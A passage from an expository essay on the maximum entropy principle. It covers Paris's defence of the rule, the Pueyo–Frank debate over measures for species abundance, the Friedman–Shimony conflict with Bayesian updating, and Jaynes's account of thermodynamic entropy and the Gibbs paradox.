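Paris answers that the 14-case description leaves out our knowledge that the die's six faces are alike. For comparison, he imagines a solid with 14 faces about which we know nothing else, so the sensible probability for each face is 1/14. If we sort these faces into six groups, with face 1 alone in the first, and apply the rule to the groups, face 1 gets a probability of 1/6, which looks wrong. The equations are the same as for the die, but this time the finer description gives the sensible result. So Paris blames the user, who writes down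 only part of what they know and then uses the rest to ridicule the answer. He adds that anyone who really thinks the comparison with the side faces is relevant should include the same comparison for every other way of numbering the faces, which brings the probability of a one back to 1/6.

This is a good defence of the rule as a way of drawing conclusions from a complete description. But it relies heavily on whoever writes the description to include all the relevant knowledge, and Paris concedes that he can't say in general which knowledge is relevant. He leaves facts about his dog out of a problem about dice because of a "gut feeling". The reply also works best when it can appeal to a symmetry. A person who doesn't know whether 14 cases or six is the natural division has no missing fact to add to the description.

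A reference measure solves the technical problem. We can give each face a weight of 1/6 and divide that weight among its cases, so that each of the three cases for a six gets 1/18. Minimising relative entropy with an average of 4.5 then gives a six a probability of 0.347 however finely we split the faces. So discrete problems need a measure just as continuous ones do, and we overlook it only because it is usually uniform. On the randomness reading, the equal weights are a fact about symmetrical dice that we can check by throwing them, whereas on the ignorance reading they express a judgement that nothing we know favours one face over another.

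### How many species are rare?

Two biologists have argued about the choice of measure for real data on species abundance. In a large sample of moths or plankton, most species are rare and a few are very common. This pattern often fits the log-series well, a formula in which the share of species with n individuals is proportional to θⁿ/n, where θ is slightly less than 1.

*The maximum entropy formalism and the idiosyncratic theory of biodiversity* (Pueyo, He and Zillio, 2007) derived the log-series by Jaynes's method, assuming that every species is ecologically different from every other. If we know which species we are looking at, its abundance can tell us the size of the sample. In the Mediterranean, we would estimate about 30 litres of water from 100,000 cells of one common species, and about 10,000 litres from the same number of cells of a rarer one. If we don't know the species, these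 differences should cancel out, and its abundance should give us no information about anything else, including the size of the sample. A uniform distribution doesn't meet this condition. Suppose that the species in 100 litres of sea water had abundances spread evenly between zero and ten million cells. In 10 litres they would be spread between zero and one million, so we could estimate the volume of water from the abundance of a single unnamed species.

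The measure that contains no information about the volume is 1/n, which makes every order of magnitude equally probable. Pueyo and his colleagues then added one constraint, a finite average number of individuals per species. Multiplying 1/n by the usual exponential factor exp(−λn) gives the log-series, with θ = exp(−λ).

The choice of measure greatly changes the prediction. One set of Mediterranean diatoms (single-celled algae) contains 112,352 individuals from 107 species. With the measure 1/n, the rule predicts about 12 species with just one individual each. With a uniform measure and the same average, it predicts 0.1 such species. Only the first prediction is realistic, and Pueyo and colleagues report that the log-series fits these diatoms with no significant error.

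Steven Frank, who explains common patterns by fluctuations that cancel, objected to this derivation. Frank (2010), in *Measurement scale in maximum entropy models of species abundance*, credits Pueyo's group with the basic approach but says that they took a long route to Jeffreys's old rule and tied it too closely to ecological details. He used a uniform measure and changed the constraint. Instead of fixing the average of the abundance y, he fixed the average of

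T(y) = y + b log y

For small y, the logarithm dominates, so what matters is the ratio between two abundances. For large y, what matters is the difference. The rule then gives

p(y) ∝ exp(−λT(y)) = y^(−λb) exp(−λy)

This is the gamma distribution, which includes the log-series as the case λb = 1. Frank argued that it fits most communities well, and that many different ecological processes must share this scale of measurement. He admitted he couldn't yet explain why. His one worked example is a population with limited room to grow, whose random fluctuations are proportional to its size. Its abundance follows a gamma distribution. But by his formulas, the exponent of y matches the log-series value of −1 only if the variance of the fluctuations is twice the growth rate.

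### Pueyo's reply

Pueyo (2012), in *Comparison of two views of maximum entropy in biodiversity*, lists three differences between his group's approach and Frank's. His group derived the measure from a symmetry, while Frank assumed it was uniform. His group fixed only the average abundance, while Frank fixed the average of T and chose b afterwards to fit the data. His group treated departures from the log-series as small disturbances of the maximum-entropy state, while Frank treated the whole gamma distribution as the maximum-entropy state.

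Pueyo's main objection is that the uniform measure has the same problem as the cube, because y and log y can't both be uniform. Jaynes's symmetries fix the measure before anyone knows the result. According to Pueyo, Frank replaced Jaynes's variety of measures with a variety of constraints but had no comparable principle for choosing among them. Frank had accused Pueyo's group of adding a second constraint just to get the gamma distribution. Pueyo denies this and says the constraint came out of the mathematics of small disturbances. He also claims an advantage for his approach, because the exponent of y in real communities is usually close to −1, as expected if the log-series is the starting point, whereas Frank's constraint allows any value.

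To get the log-series for the diatoms from Frank's formula, b must equal 1/λ, which is about 9,600 for these species. A community with a different average needs a different b. Pueyo's group gets the log-series for both communities by adjusting only the average.

### Could data decide?

Counts of species can't decide between the two derivations of the log-series, because they lead to the same formula. Since 1/y equals exp(−log y), we can always move a factor from the measure into the constraints:

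(1/y) exp(−λy) = exp(−λ(y + (1/λ) log y))

On the left, 1/y is part of the measure, as Pueyo prefers. On the right, the measure is uniform and the logarithm is part of Frank's constraint. Any measure that is never zero can be moved into the constraint in the same way.

Neither Frank nor Pueyo thought a good fit could settle the matter. Frank compared maximum entropy to calculus, which nobody tests against data. Pueyo wrote that the choice of an uninformative measure "can never be based on empirical data", only on logic. If logic had favoured the uniform measure, he said, its unrealistic prediction for the diatoms would have shown that an important constraint was missing. Jaynes reasoned the same way about Mr. A. But Pueyo's position is hard to reconcile with the 2007 paper, which rejected the uniform measure partly because the volume of water can't be inferred from real plankton. Pueyo could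 avoid the conflict by treating the plankton as an illustration and basing the argument only on not knowing the size of the sample.

Pueyo draws on both sides of the larger dispute. Like Jaynes, he derives the measure from a lack of information, but he uses it to express a hypothesis about nature, which is that evolution is so complex that the abundances of species are largely random. Our lack of information wouldn't make that hypothesis true.

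Frank later adopted the factor 1/n himself, for a different reason. In *Invariance in ecological pattern*, which he wrote with the ecologist Jordi Bascompte, the starting point is that births and deaths change a population in proportion to its size. The natural scale for such a process is r = log n, so they measure randomness on that scale. With a uniform measure over r and a fixed average abundance, the rule gives a density proportional to exp(−λeʳ). To convert this to a density for n, we use dr = dn/n, which gives

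p(n) ∝ (1/n) exp(−λn)

This is the log-series again, without the adjustable b. They point out that Harte, who measured randomness on the scale of n, needed an extra constraint on energy use to get the log-series. They argue that we have no reason to assume in advance that the process is random on the scale we use to count animals.

Frank and Jaynes both find the measure by asking what stays the same under a change of scale. Jaynes answers that a person's state of knowledge does, while *Common probability patterns arise from simple invariances* (Frank, 2016) applies the question to the pattern itself. For Frank, explaining a pattern means showing how a process produces that invariance.

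Other evidence can therefore bear on Frank's measure even though counts of species can't. Suppose the fish populations in a lake change mainly because a warden adds and removes fish, in numbers that don't depend on how many are already there. On Frank's account, the natural scale for this lake is n rather than log n, so 1/n would be the wrong measure. On Pueyo's account, 1/n remains the right starting point for anyone who doesn't know about the warden, and anyone who does should add that information as a constraint.

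Harte's own theory prompted a similar argument. Favretti (2017), in *Remarks on the Maximum Entropy Principle*, observed that two people who describe a system with different variables will generally maximise different entropies. He built a rival to Harte's model that starts from the same prior knowledge but makes different predictions, and argued that his was the correct one because it agrees with a count of the possible states. Harte (2018), in *Maximum Entropy and Theory Construction*, replied that theorists may define the basic elements of their theories as they like, and that "nature is the final arbiter". That reply suits the randomness reading, which treats the choice of variables as part of a hypothesis about the ecosystem. A follower of Jaynes can't use it, because a measure chosen for the success of its predictions no longer describes what someone knew beforehand.

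## Is the rule compatible with Bayesian updating?

Jaynes gave the maximum-entropy rule and Bayes' theorem separate jobs. In 1968 he presented the rule as a step towards assigning prior probabilities, which the theorem revises as data arrive. Suppose the visitor to the workshop knows only that the die averages 4.5. The rule then gives a six a probability of 0.347 on the next toss. If somebody glimpses the result and says the number is even, Bayes' theorem rules out the odd faces and rescales the rest, which raises the probability of a six to 0.587.

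This works as long as we know which information to use in each step. Here we treat the even number as data and the average as a constraint. But the average in Jaynes's problem came from observed tosses, so we could also have treated it as data and applied Bayes' theorem. If both methods are sound, they should give the same answer.

### A probability that can only fall

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony proved that the maximum entropy rule and Bayesian updating agree only under a strange condition. Their argument concerned the energy levels of a physical system, but it also applies to a die.

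Before the visitor hears any average, the rule gives each face a probability of 1/6, so a three or a four has a probability of 1/3. Suppose that learning the average always leads to the maximum-entropy distribution for that average. With x for exp(λ), as before, the probability of a three or a four is then

p₃ + p₄ = (x³ + x⁴)/(x + x² + x³ + x⁴ + x⁵ + x⁶)

The numerator is x³(1 + x) and the denominator is x(1 + x)(1 + x² + x⁴), so

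p₃ + p₄ = 1/(x² + 1 + x⁻²)

The denominator is at least 3 because x² + x⁻² − 2 = (x − 1/x)² is never negative. It equals 3 only when x = 1, which corresponds to an average of 3.5. For an average of 4.5, p₃ + p₄ is 0.280.

The rules of probability require the visitor's present probability for a three or a four to equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible report, weighted by how probable each report is. The present probability is 1/3. A report that the average is 3.5 would leave it at 1/3, and any other report would lower it. The visitor must therefore already be certain that the average will be 3.5.

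In the physical version, λ = 0 corresponds to an infinite temperature, so someone who knows only a system's energy levels would have to be certain that it is infinitely hot. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, also explained the problem without algebra, arguing that a probability was too high to begin with if evidence of a certain kind might lower it but could never raise it.

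The 1971 proof needed one outcome to have exactly the average value, so it did not cover a fair die, whose average is 3.5 spots. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, removed this requirement. For any fixed λ other than zero, the curve exp(λf)/Z, drawn against f, bends upwards everywhere, and so does any weighted average of such curves. Such a curve can't have the same height at three different values of f. But if three or more outcomes have different values of f, then under a uniform prior the average curve must have the same height at all of them. So λ must be zero with probability 1.

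### Can we condition on an average?

Jaynes replied that Bayes' theorem doesn't apply to such constraints. We can condition on an event, such as the die showing an even number. But the statement "the expected number of spots is 4.5" describes a probability distribution, and no throw of the die can make it true or false. *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates*, a forum post, similarly motivates the maximum entropy rule by saying that an expected value has the wrong "type signature" for Bayes' theorem, a programming term that here means it is the wrong kind of input.

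Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, saw no conflict. They noted that "the expected value is 3.5" leads to the same distribution as "I have no reason to choose one face over another", and concluded that the two statements mean the same thing. (Their own example had seven outcomes rather than the six of a die.) Friedman answered that this assumes the rule is correct, which was the point in dispute. Someone with enough evidence to fix the expected value at 3.5 is in a different position from someone with no evidence. Two other defenders, Gage and Hestenes, argued that a uniform distribution already implies an expected value of 3.5, so that value is certain. Friedman objected that a prior is tentative. If its expected value were certain, it would be hard to see how evidence could lead to a different one.

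He also pointed out that no finite amount of evidence can fix an expected value exactly, so it might be more reasonable to say that it lies in some interval. But if the interval is 4.4 to 4.6, the rule chooses the distribution with an average of 4.4, because that has the greatest entropy. If the interval includes 3.5, the rule chooses the uniform distribution. The probability of a three or a four still never rises.

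Jaynes was right that a requirement on someone's credences is not an event. But his reply doesn't help with his own die problem, where the information is that a long series of tosses averaged 4.5. That result is an event, and the visitor could have assigned it a probability before hearing about it.

Arthur Hobson defended Jaynes by accepting the strange conclusion. According to Shimony, Hobson proved that if the information doesn't link one toss to another, the rule makes it certain that the long-run average will be 3.5. Hobson thought this reasonable because even a "certain" prediction can fail if it uses incomplete information, as this one may if the die is loaded.

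Shimony replied by considering the die's centre of mass. If it is slightly nearer one face, the opposite face comes up more often. We know only that it is somewhere inside the die, and nearly all positions give a long-run average other than 3.5. Hobson's conclusion therefore gives zero probability to almost the whole volume of the die, which is hard to call an expression of ignorance. Hobson could say that using one die throughout does link the tosses, but then his theorem would no longer apply to the die. Friedman and Shimony's argument still would, because it never assumed unlinked tosses.

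### Knowing which average matters

Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, blames the paradox on confusing two kinds of ignorance. His example is a three-sided die. If we know nothing about it, each face should get a probability of 1/3. Suppose we reason instead that the expected number of spots must have some value r, so we apply the rule for each r and average the results. If every r from 1 to 3 is equally probable, a two gets a probability of only 0.236, although we supposedly knew nothing that counts against twos.

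The bias comes from choosing to average the number of spots. If we relabel the faces so that 1 counts as 2, 2 counts as 3 and 3 counts as 1, the same procedure makes ones improbable instead. Caticha concludes that averaging over r is correct only for someone who knows that the number of spots is the relevant quantity for this die but doesn't know its expected value. Likewise, knowing that a gas is in thermal equilibrium at an unknown temperature differs from knowing nothing about the gas.

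This explains why two descriptions that seem to express equal ignorance lead to different probabilities. But Caticha also allows us to impose a known expected value even if we don't know whether the quantity is relevant. Suppose that a friend will tell us the expected number of spots tomorrow, and we will then apply the rule. Today we give a two a probability of 1/3, but we already know that tomorrow's probability will be at most 1/3. If the friend might equally well report the expected value of any of the relabelled quantities, the expected changes cancel out. Once we know that the friend will report the number of spots, they no longer cancel.

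### Supposing instead of learning

Foreseeable changes like this one can cost money. Suppose the visitor buys a ticket for 33p that pays £1 if the next toss is a three or a four. After hearing that the average was 4.5, the visitor thinks the ticket is worth 28p and sells it back for that price. The dealer makes 5p without knowing anything about the die, and would have made some profit after any report except 3.5.

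Skyrms (1987), in *Updating, supposing, and maxent*, judged the rule by whether a person's credences fit together over time in this way, and found it unsuitable as a general method of learning. He thought it worked better as a method of supposing, which takes us from one set of chances to another. For example, if we suppose that a fair die had instead been made to average 4.5, the rule gives the distribution with that average that is closest to the fair one in relative entropy.

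Our probabilities under different suppositions don't have to average out to our current ones, as our probabilities after different possible reports do. Supposing that the die had been made to average 2.5 makes threes and fours less probable, and so does supposing that it had been made to average 4.5. Neither supposition gives us a reason to expect fewer threes and fours from the fair die on the table.

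Skyrms's proposal avoids the Friedman–Shimony result, but it changes Jaynes's question. Jaynes's reasoner has heard a report about actual tosses and isn't imagining a different die. Even for an imagined die, the closest distribution may be wrong. This workshop loads its dice by favouring six, so if it had made the die to average 4.5, a six would have had a chance of one half.

### Why set the expected value to the observed one?

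Jaynes's solution also depends on taking the average of past tosses as the expected value for the next one before maximising entropy. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, calls this step the constraint rule. He finds Jaynes's argument for it unsatisfactory and shows that the choice of constraint rule is crucial to whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayesian conditioning.

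Caticha identifies what is missing from Jaynes's argument. Suppose we already know that the die's probabilities have the form exp(λf)/Z, where f is the number of spots. If N independent tosses average a, the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence is

N(λa − log Z)

The slope with respect to λ is zero when a = d log Z/dλ, which is the expected value of f. So the λ that makes the observed tosses most probable also makes the expected value equal the observed average. But a Bayesian has a prior density g(λ) as well. At the most probable value of λ after the tosses,

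expected value = a + (1/N) d log g/dλ

The second term pulls the expected value away from the observed average. Suppose g is a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, which expresses a mild belief that the die is nearly fair. If ten tosses average 4.5, the expected value is 4.03. After 1,000 tosses with the same average, it is 4.49. The constraint rule is therefore a good approximation only for long series of tosses.

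Caticha's second objection is that we have no reason to impose one average as a constraint unless something in our knowledge singles it out. Somebody with a record of every toss knows the average number of spots, but also the averages of its square, its cube and every other function of it. Cheeseman and Stutz, in a NASA paper also called *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, describe the treatment of uncertain constraint values as a "long standing mystery". They note that Jaynes's approach treats the observed values as exact.

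Moving the expected value closer to 3.5 doesn't remove the conflict that Friedman and Shimony found, because the probability of a three or a four is below 1/3 for every expected value except 3.5. The Bayesian with the normal distribution for λ avoids this conflict only because their probability of a three or a four was about 0.317 before the first toss, instead of 1/3.

### Putting the tosses into Bayes' theorem

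The alternative is to treat the reported average as an event from the start. This requires a prior over the chances of the die or, for someone who doesn't believe in chances, over the long-run frequencies.

Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, consider a three-sided die from a novelty shop. A friend has tossed it many times and tells us only that the average was 2. The maximum-entropy rule gives each face a probability of 1/3. But an average of 2 only requires ones and threes to be equally common, so the chance of a two could be anything from 0 to 1. If every value in that range is equally probable, a two has a probability of 1/2, and a one and a three have 1/4 each.

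The same reasoning works for other averages. If the average differs from 2 by d, the chance of a two lies between 0 and 1 − d, so the probability of a two is (1 − d)/2.

| Reported average | Probability of a two, maximum entropy | Probability of a two, all chances equally probable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or 2.8 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| 1.5 or 2.5 | 0.268 | 0.250 |
| 1.8 or 2.2 | 0.323 | 0.400 |
| 2.0 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

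In the last column, a report near 2 raises the probability of a two above 1/3, and a report further away lowers it. Weighted by the probability of each report, the resulting probabilities average exactly 1/3, as they should. In the middle column, no report raises the probability above 1/3, so the weighted result can equal 1/3 only if the reported average is certain to be 2.

*On an objective basis for the maximum entropy principle*, a letter in reply, argues that the maximum-entropy answer has the stronger objective basis, rooted in information theory, and raises technical objections to the Bayesian analysis. The counting results in information theory that favour equal probabilities, such as the conditional limit theorem, assume that all sequences are equally probable, and we have little reason to assume that of a die from a novelty shop. The two methods nearly agree when the belief in fairness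 is stronger. For someone as confident as if they had seen each face 50 times, the probability of a two is 0.336 after a reported average of 2.

*Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (2025) points out that any method of updating, not just the maximum-entropy rule, restricts the probabilities of future evidence if we fix the prior on the outcomes and require conditioning to agree with the method. It interprets Hobson's position as suggesting that such restrictions are not by themselves a reason to reject a method. That seems right, but some restrictions are much harsher than others. The middle column of the table allows only one opinion about the die, while the last column requires only that the expected distance between the reported average and 2 be one third of a spot, which many opinions would satisfy.

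For the ordinary die, van Enk's uniform prior over the chances came close to Jaynes's probabilities without matching them. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, looks instead for a prior that would lead to Jaynes's numbers. He assumes that the tosses are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their joint probability, and gives the long-run frequencies q a prior density roughly proportional to

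exp(L H(q))

where L is a number that we choose. The larger L is, the more strongly the prior favours frequencies with high entropy. A long series of N tosses rules out nearly all frequencies that don't match the observed average, and the prior then picks the one with the greatest entropy among those that remain. This gives Jaynes's answer if L is large and N is much larger still. If L is much larger than N, the prior overwhelms the data, and every face stays at about 1/6.

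The Friedman–Shimony result applies here too. With L = 50, the prior for the long-run average has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.24, so an average of 4.5 would be very surprising. As L grows, the agreement with the rule improves, and this person comes closer to the certainty that Friedman and Shimony said the rule requires.

With few tosses, the exchangeable model and the rule give very different answers. Porta Mana considers two tosses that average 6, so both were sixes. With the observed average as a constraint, the rule makes another six certain, while the exchangeable model with L = 50 gives it a probability of about 0.20. If two tosses average 5, the maximum-entropy distribution gives a one a probability of about 0.02. That may be tolerable as a prediction of the third toss, but it is wrong about the first two, since neither can have been a one.

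Seidenfeld had already shown in 1986 that no exchangeable model can match the rule exactly if we use observed averages as constraints, as Jaynes did for his die. For example, the average after one toss is a whole number and can't be 3.5, so the rule lowers the probability of a three or a four on the next toss below 1/3 whatever comes up. But in an exchangeable model that starts with equal probabilities for the faces, that probability must still be 1/3 when averaged over the possible results of the first toss.

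Porta Mana concludes that maximum entropy is "not a principle at all", because the answer comes from the choice of prior. A follower of Jaynes could try to justify that prior by an argument about ignorance, but this doesn't determine L, which controls how many tosses it takes to change our minds, as λ does in Carnap's formula.

### Bayes' theorem as a special case

Caticha and Giffin try to end the conflict by making relative entropy the more general method. They start with a joint prior q(x, θ) over possible data x and hypotheses θ, and look for the new distribution p that departs least from it. The relative entropy between the two splits into two parts:

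Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)] + Σ p(x) Σ p(θ|x) log[p(θ|x)/q(θ|x)]

If we observe the data x′, the constraint is p(x′) = 1, which fixes the first part. The second part reaches its minimum of zero when p(θ|x′) = q(θ|x′), the posterior given by Bayes' theorem.

For example, suppose that a die is equally likely to be fair or to be the workshop's die, which lands six half the time. We toss it and see a six. Before the toss, the probability of having the workshop's die and getting a six was 1/4, and the probability of having the fair die and getting a six was 1/12, so minimising relative entropy gives a probability of 3/4 that the die is the workshop's. The method also handles uncertain evidence, which Bayes' theorem in its usual form does not. If bad light leaves us only 80% sure that the die landed six, the probability that it is the workshop's is 0.675. This matches the result of a rule that the philosopher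 Richard Jeffrey had proposed for uncertain evidence.

Caticha and Giffin infer that maximum entropy and Bayesian updating are "completely compatible". Their derivation is correct, but it covers constraints that fix the probabilities of events. Friedman and Shimony's argument concerns constraints on an average. For these, maximum entropy gives the same answers as before, so the probability of a three or a four can still only fall.

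Another difficulty is that the order of the steps can matter. The visitor who first imposed an average of 4.5 and then learned that the number was even gave a six a probability of 0.587. If we rule out the odd faces first and then impose an average of 4.5, we get 0.466. With Bayes' theorem alone, the order of the evidence makes no difference. Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, discuss when to process such constraints in sequence and when to process them together. The two results answer different problems, though "average = 4.5" could describe either. In the first, 4.5 was the expected value before the visitor learned that the number was even, and learning this changed it to 4.91. In the second, the expected value is still 4.5 after the odd faces are ruled out.

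Recent work uses the rule to fill one of the gaps in conditioning. Suppose a point is chosen uniformly at random on a globe, and we learn that it is on a particular great circle through the poles. If we treat this circle as the limit of a thin wedge between neighbouring meridians, points near the equator are more probable than points near the poles, because the wedge is wider there. If we treat it as the limit of a band of constant width, all points on the circle are equally probable. We can't use the usual formula for conditioning to choose between these answers, because the circle has probability zero. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) approaches the circle through a series of maximum-entropy distributions that depend only on each point's distance from it. Where conditioning is unambiguous, the method agrees with Bayes' theorem. Someone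 who uses it still has to choose how to measure distance, much as Jaynes had to choose a reference measure for the cube.

### What a constraint has to be

On the ignorance reading, a constraint must be a requirement on a person's credences. The visitor has some reason to expect 4.5 spots and adopts the least committed distribution with that expected value. But it is hard to find a reason that isn't also an event the visitor could condition on. Past tosses are events, and so is a trusted mechanic's statement that 4.5 is the right expected value. Conditioning on that statement requires a prior over what mechanics say about dice, which few people have. The rule is most useful to someone who has information but no worked-out opinion about how likely that information was. Someone who has such an opinion should use Bayes' theorem, even if the result has lower entropy than the rule would give.

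On the randomness reading, a constraint must be a claim about the process, for example that the die's chances depend only on the number of spots and give an average of 4.5 spots. The rule then gives the chances that the claim implies. Nobody has to expect different claims to balance out, and we can compare them by applying Bayes' theorem to the tosses. Caticha's correction to the constraint rule is based on this model, with a single unknown average.

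The claim is very strong, though. Porta Mana considers someone who assumes that the average of past tosses contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. A theorem from the 1930s shows that this person's probabilities must be a mixture of distributions of the form r exp(λf)/Z, where r is a fixed starting distribution. With a uniform r and a long series averaging 4.5, the prediction is the same as Jaynes's. Learning that half of those tosses were sixes wouldn't change the prediction, because the assumption has already made the number of sixes irrelevant. The person could learn from the sixes only if they had given some probability to a different model of the die from the start.

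## Is the entropy of a gas a fact about the gas or about what we know?

Physicists had a quantity called entropy long before anyone connected it with information, and they measure its changes with a heater and a thermometer. On the ignorance reading, it is puzzling that we can learn anything about what a person doesn't know from such instruments. The randomness reading is puzzling too, because the molecules of a gas have just one arrangement at any moment, and a single arrangement has no probabilities to put into H.

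### Three definitions of entropy

The German physicist Rudolf Clausius introduced entropy in the 1860s by defining its changes. If a body slowly takes in a small amount of heat δQ at absolute temperature T, its entropy S rises by

dS = δQ/T

One mole of a dilute gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, slowly expands against a piston to twice its original volume while its surroundings keep it at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. The gas does RT log 2 = 1,729 joules of work, where R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. It takes in the same amount of heat, so its entropy rises by 1,729/300, or 5.76 joules per kelvin.

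Boltzmann explained this number by counting. A microstate specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate specifies only a few large-scale quantities, such as volume and energy, and very many microstates share it. If W is the volume they occupy in the space of all microstates (phase space), Boltzmann's entropy is

S = k log W

When the gas doubles in volume, each of its N molecules has twice as much room, so W grows by a factor of 2ᴺ and S rises by Nk log 2. For one mole, Nk equals R, so the rise is again 5.76 joules per kelvin.

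Gibbs's entropy belongs to a probability distribution over microstates. It is kH, with an integral in place of the sum, and it equals Boltzmann's entropy, k log W, if the distribution is uniform over the macrostate. The two are therefore easy to confuse, but Boltzmann's has a value for an individual gas once we choose the quantities that define its macrostate. Brown and Mackey (2015) find it curious and disturbing that Gibbs's method gives a sensible equilibrium entropy even though experimenters always measure a single system.

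### From average energy to temperature

Gibbs's entropy agrees with Clausius's if we choose the distribution by the maximum-entropy rule. With the average energy U as the only constraint, the rule gives

pᵢ = exp(−βEᵢ)/Z

where β is minus the Lagrange multiplier. To find out what β means, Kuić considers a small, slow change. Since U = Σ pᵢEᵢ, it changes by

δU = Σ pᵢ δEᵢ + Σ Eᵢ δpᵢ

The first sum is work, because moving a piston changes the energies of the states themselves. The second is the heat δQ, which changes only how probable the states are. The changes in the probabilities add up to zero, so H changes by

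δH = −Σ δpᵢ log pᵢ = β Σ Eᵢ δpᵢ = β δQ

This matches Clausius's formula if S = kH and β = 1/kT. With this β, the solution is Gibbs's canonical distribution, in which a state with kT more energy than another is 37% as probable.

The result also holds for liquids and dense gases, whose molecules exert strong forces on each other. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, Jaynes (1965) contrasted it with another formula of Boltzmann's, which uses the distribution of one molecule at a time. That formula gives the entropy the substance would have at the same temperature and density without those forces.

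### Jaynes's proof of the second law

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never falls, but Gibbs's entropy doesn't seem to explain why it ever rises. A region of phase space keeps its volume as the microstates in it evolve (Liouville's theorem), so the Gibbs entropy of an isolated gas is constant. Suppose we remove a partition and the gas rushes into an empty chamber of equal size. Once the gas settles, its measured entropy is 5.76 joules per kelvin higher, but the Gibbs entropy of the distribution we started with hasn't changed.

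*Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) argues that when the two entropies differ, as they can away from equilibrium, Boltzmann's is the thermodynamic one. McGlynn (2025) reports that the constancy of Gibbs's entropy still troubles students and teachers, and defends the answer Jaynes gave decades earlier.

Jaynes used the constancy of the Gibbs entropy as a premise. Before we remove the partition, the gas is in equilibrium, so its Gibbs entropy equals its measured entropy, S₁. After the gas expands, its Gibbs entropy is still S₁. Its new measured entropy, S₂, is the greatest Gibbs entropy of any distribution that fits the new conditions. The original distribution has evolved into one that fits them, provided that it correctly predicts the energy, so S₂ cannot be less than S₁.

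Someone who repeats an experiment while controlling only the volume and energy of a gas starts with a different microstate each time, from anywhere in a region of phase space with volume W₁. Those microstates evolve into a region of the same volume. If the experiment always ends in the same macrostate, that macrostate's region must contain all of them, so its volume W₂ is at least W₁.

Jaynes interpreted W₁ both as a measure of our ignorance of the microstate when we know only the large-scale quantities and as a measure of the experimenter's control over the microstate when he can manipulate only those quantities. The experimenter chooses the set of quantities. With a crystal of Rochelle salt, he might vary temperature and pressure, or temperature, strain and electric polarisation. These experiments give different entropy functions, and Jaynes considered it meaningless to ask for the crystal's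 entropy without specifying the quantities.

### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, imagined that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which nobody can yet tell apart. They differ only in that A2 dissolves in whifnium, an element not yet discovered. Half a mole of A1 is on the left of a partition and half a mole of A2 is on the right, in equal volumes at 300 kelvin. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, describe two experimenters, Alice, who can distinguish two such gases, and Bob, who can't.

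When somebody removes the partition, the gases mix. Bob notices nothing, because the temperature, pressure and energy stay the same. Putting the partition back restores everything he can measure, so he says the entropy hasn't changed. For Alice, each gas has doubled its volume, so the entropy has risen by R log 2, or 5.76 joules per kelvin. Both are right about the quantities they work with, though they describe the same atoms on the same paths.

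Alice can get work out of the difference. She replaces the partition with a whifnium piston, which lets only A2 through. Once A2 has the same pressure on both sides, only A1 exerts a net force on the piston, pushing it to the right and doing 864 joules of work. A second piston, made of another imaginary element that lets only A1 through, moves to the left and yields another 864 joules. The total is 1,729 joules, which is 300 kelvin times Alice's entropy of mixing.

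The energy comes from heat in the surroundings. To Bob, 1,729 joules of heat have turned entirely into work while the argon has stayed as it was, so he thinks the second law has failed. Jaynes called this "second law trickery". Somebody who knew that A2 was itself a mixture could play the same trick on Alice. Jaynes therefore restated the law as the claim that nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating only the quantities that define the macrostate. An apparent violation, like Mr. A's failed predictions, is a clue that another quantity matters.

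The example also resolves the puzzle in the paper's title. The entropy of mixing is R log 2 per mole for equal amounts of any two different gases, however similar, but zero for two samples of the same gas. Jaynes credited Gibbs with seeing in the 1870s that this difference does not require an abrupt change in any physical property. It depends on whether restoring the original state means returning each molecule to the side it came from.

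### Knowledge or equipment?

Jaynes thought it obvious that the work we can extract depends on our information. The number of fish you catch is an objective fact, he wrote, but it depends on what you know about fish. The argon example suggests that the work depends more directly on having the right equipment. If we explain everything about A1 and A2 to Bob but give him no whifnium, he still can't extract any work. And if Alice seals her pistons in a machine, they will deliver 1,729 joules even if everyone who understood them has died.

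Knowledge does matter when Alice builds the machine. If A1 and A2 were on the wrong sides, they would press the pistons together and she would get no work out. So the equipment has to match the gas, and the usual way to ensure that is to know which gas is where. Jaynes said that Alice's greater knowledge corresponds exactly to her greater control. The example is therefore good evidence that entropy depends on our choice of quantities, but weaker evidence that it depends on anyone's state of mind.

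*Entropy and Temperature*, a forum post, argues for an extreme form of the ignorance reading, in which temperature, too, is in the mind. It claims that a glass of hot water is cold for someone who knows the state of every molecule, because that person could extract its energy as work. But a thermometer in the glass would read the same whatever that person knew, and the water would still scald them.

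In *Two Sciences Called "Thermodynamics"*, the philosopher Myrvold (2023) asks whether a system's entropy decreases when an angel tells you its exact state without disturbing it. Some people say it obviously does, and others find the suggestion absurd. If control is what matters, the answer depends on whether you have equipment that can use what the angel told you.

### Why does milk mix with coffee?

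Karl Popper thought it absurd to explain the behaviour of molecules by what people don't know. The philosopher David Albert, in *Time and Chance* (2000), asked how our ignorance could make milk dissolve in coffee. Robertson and Prunkl point out that Albert objected to bringing ignorance into the explanation at all, not to the fact that different people are ignorant of different things.

A follower of Jaynes can agree that milk mixes into coffee because molecules move, not because we are ignorant of their exact motions. Our ignorance only affects what we should predict. In 1989 Jaynes treated diffusion this way, as a problem of inference. Suppose a cup has 900 tiny drops of milk in its left half and 100 in its right, and each drop has a 10% probability of crossing over in the next second. We should expect 90 to move right and 10 to move left. The milk spreads out even though no drop is more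 likely to cross toward the emptier side, and the arithmetic is the same whether the 10% is a credence or a chance.

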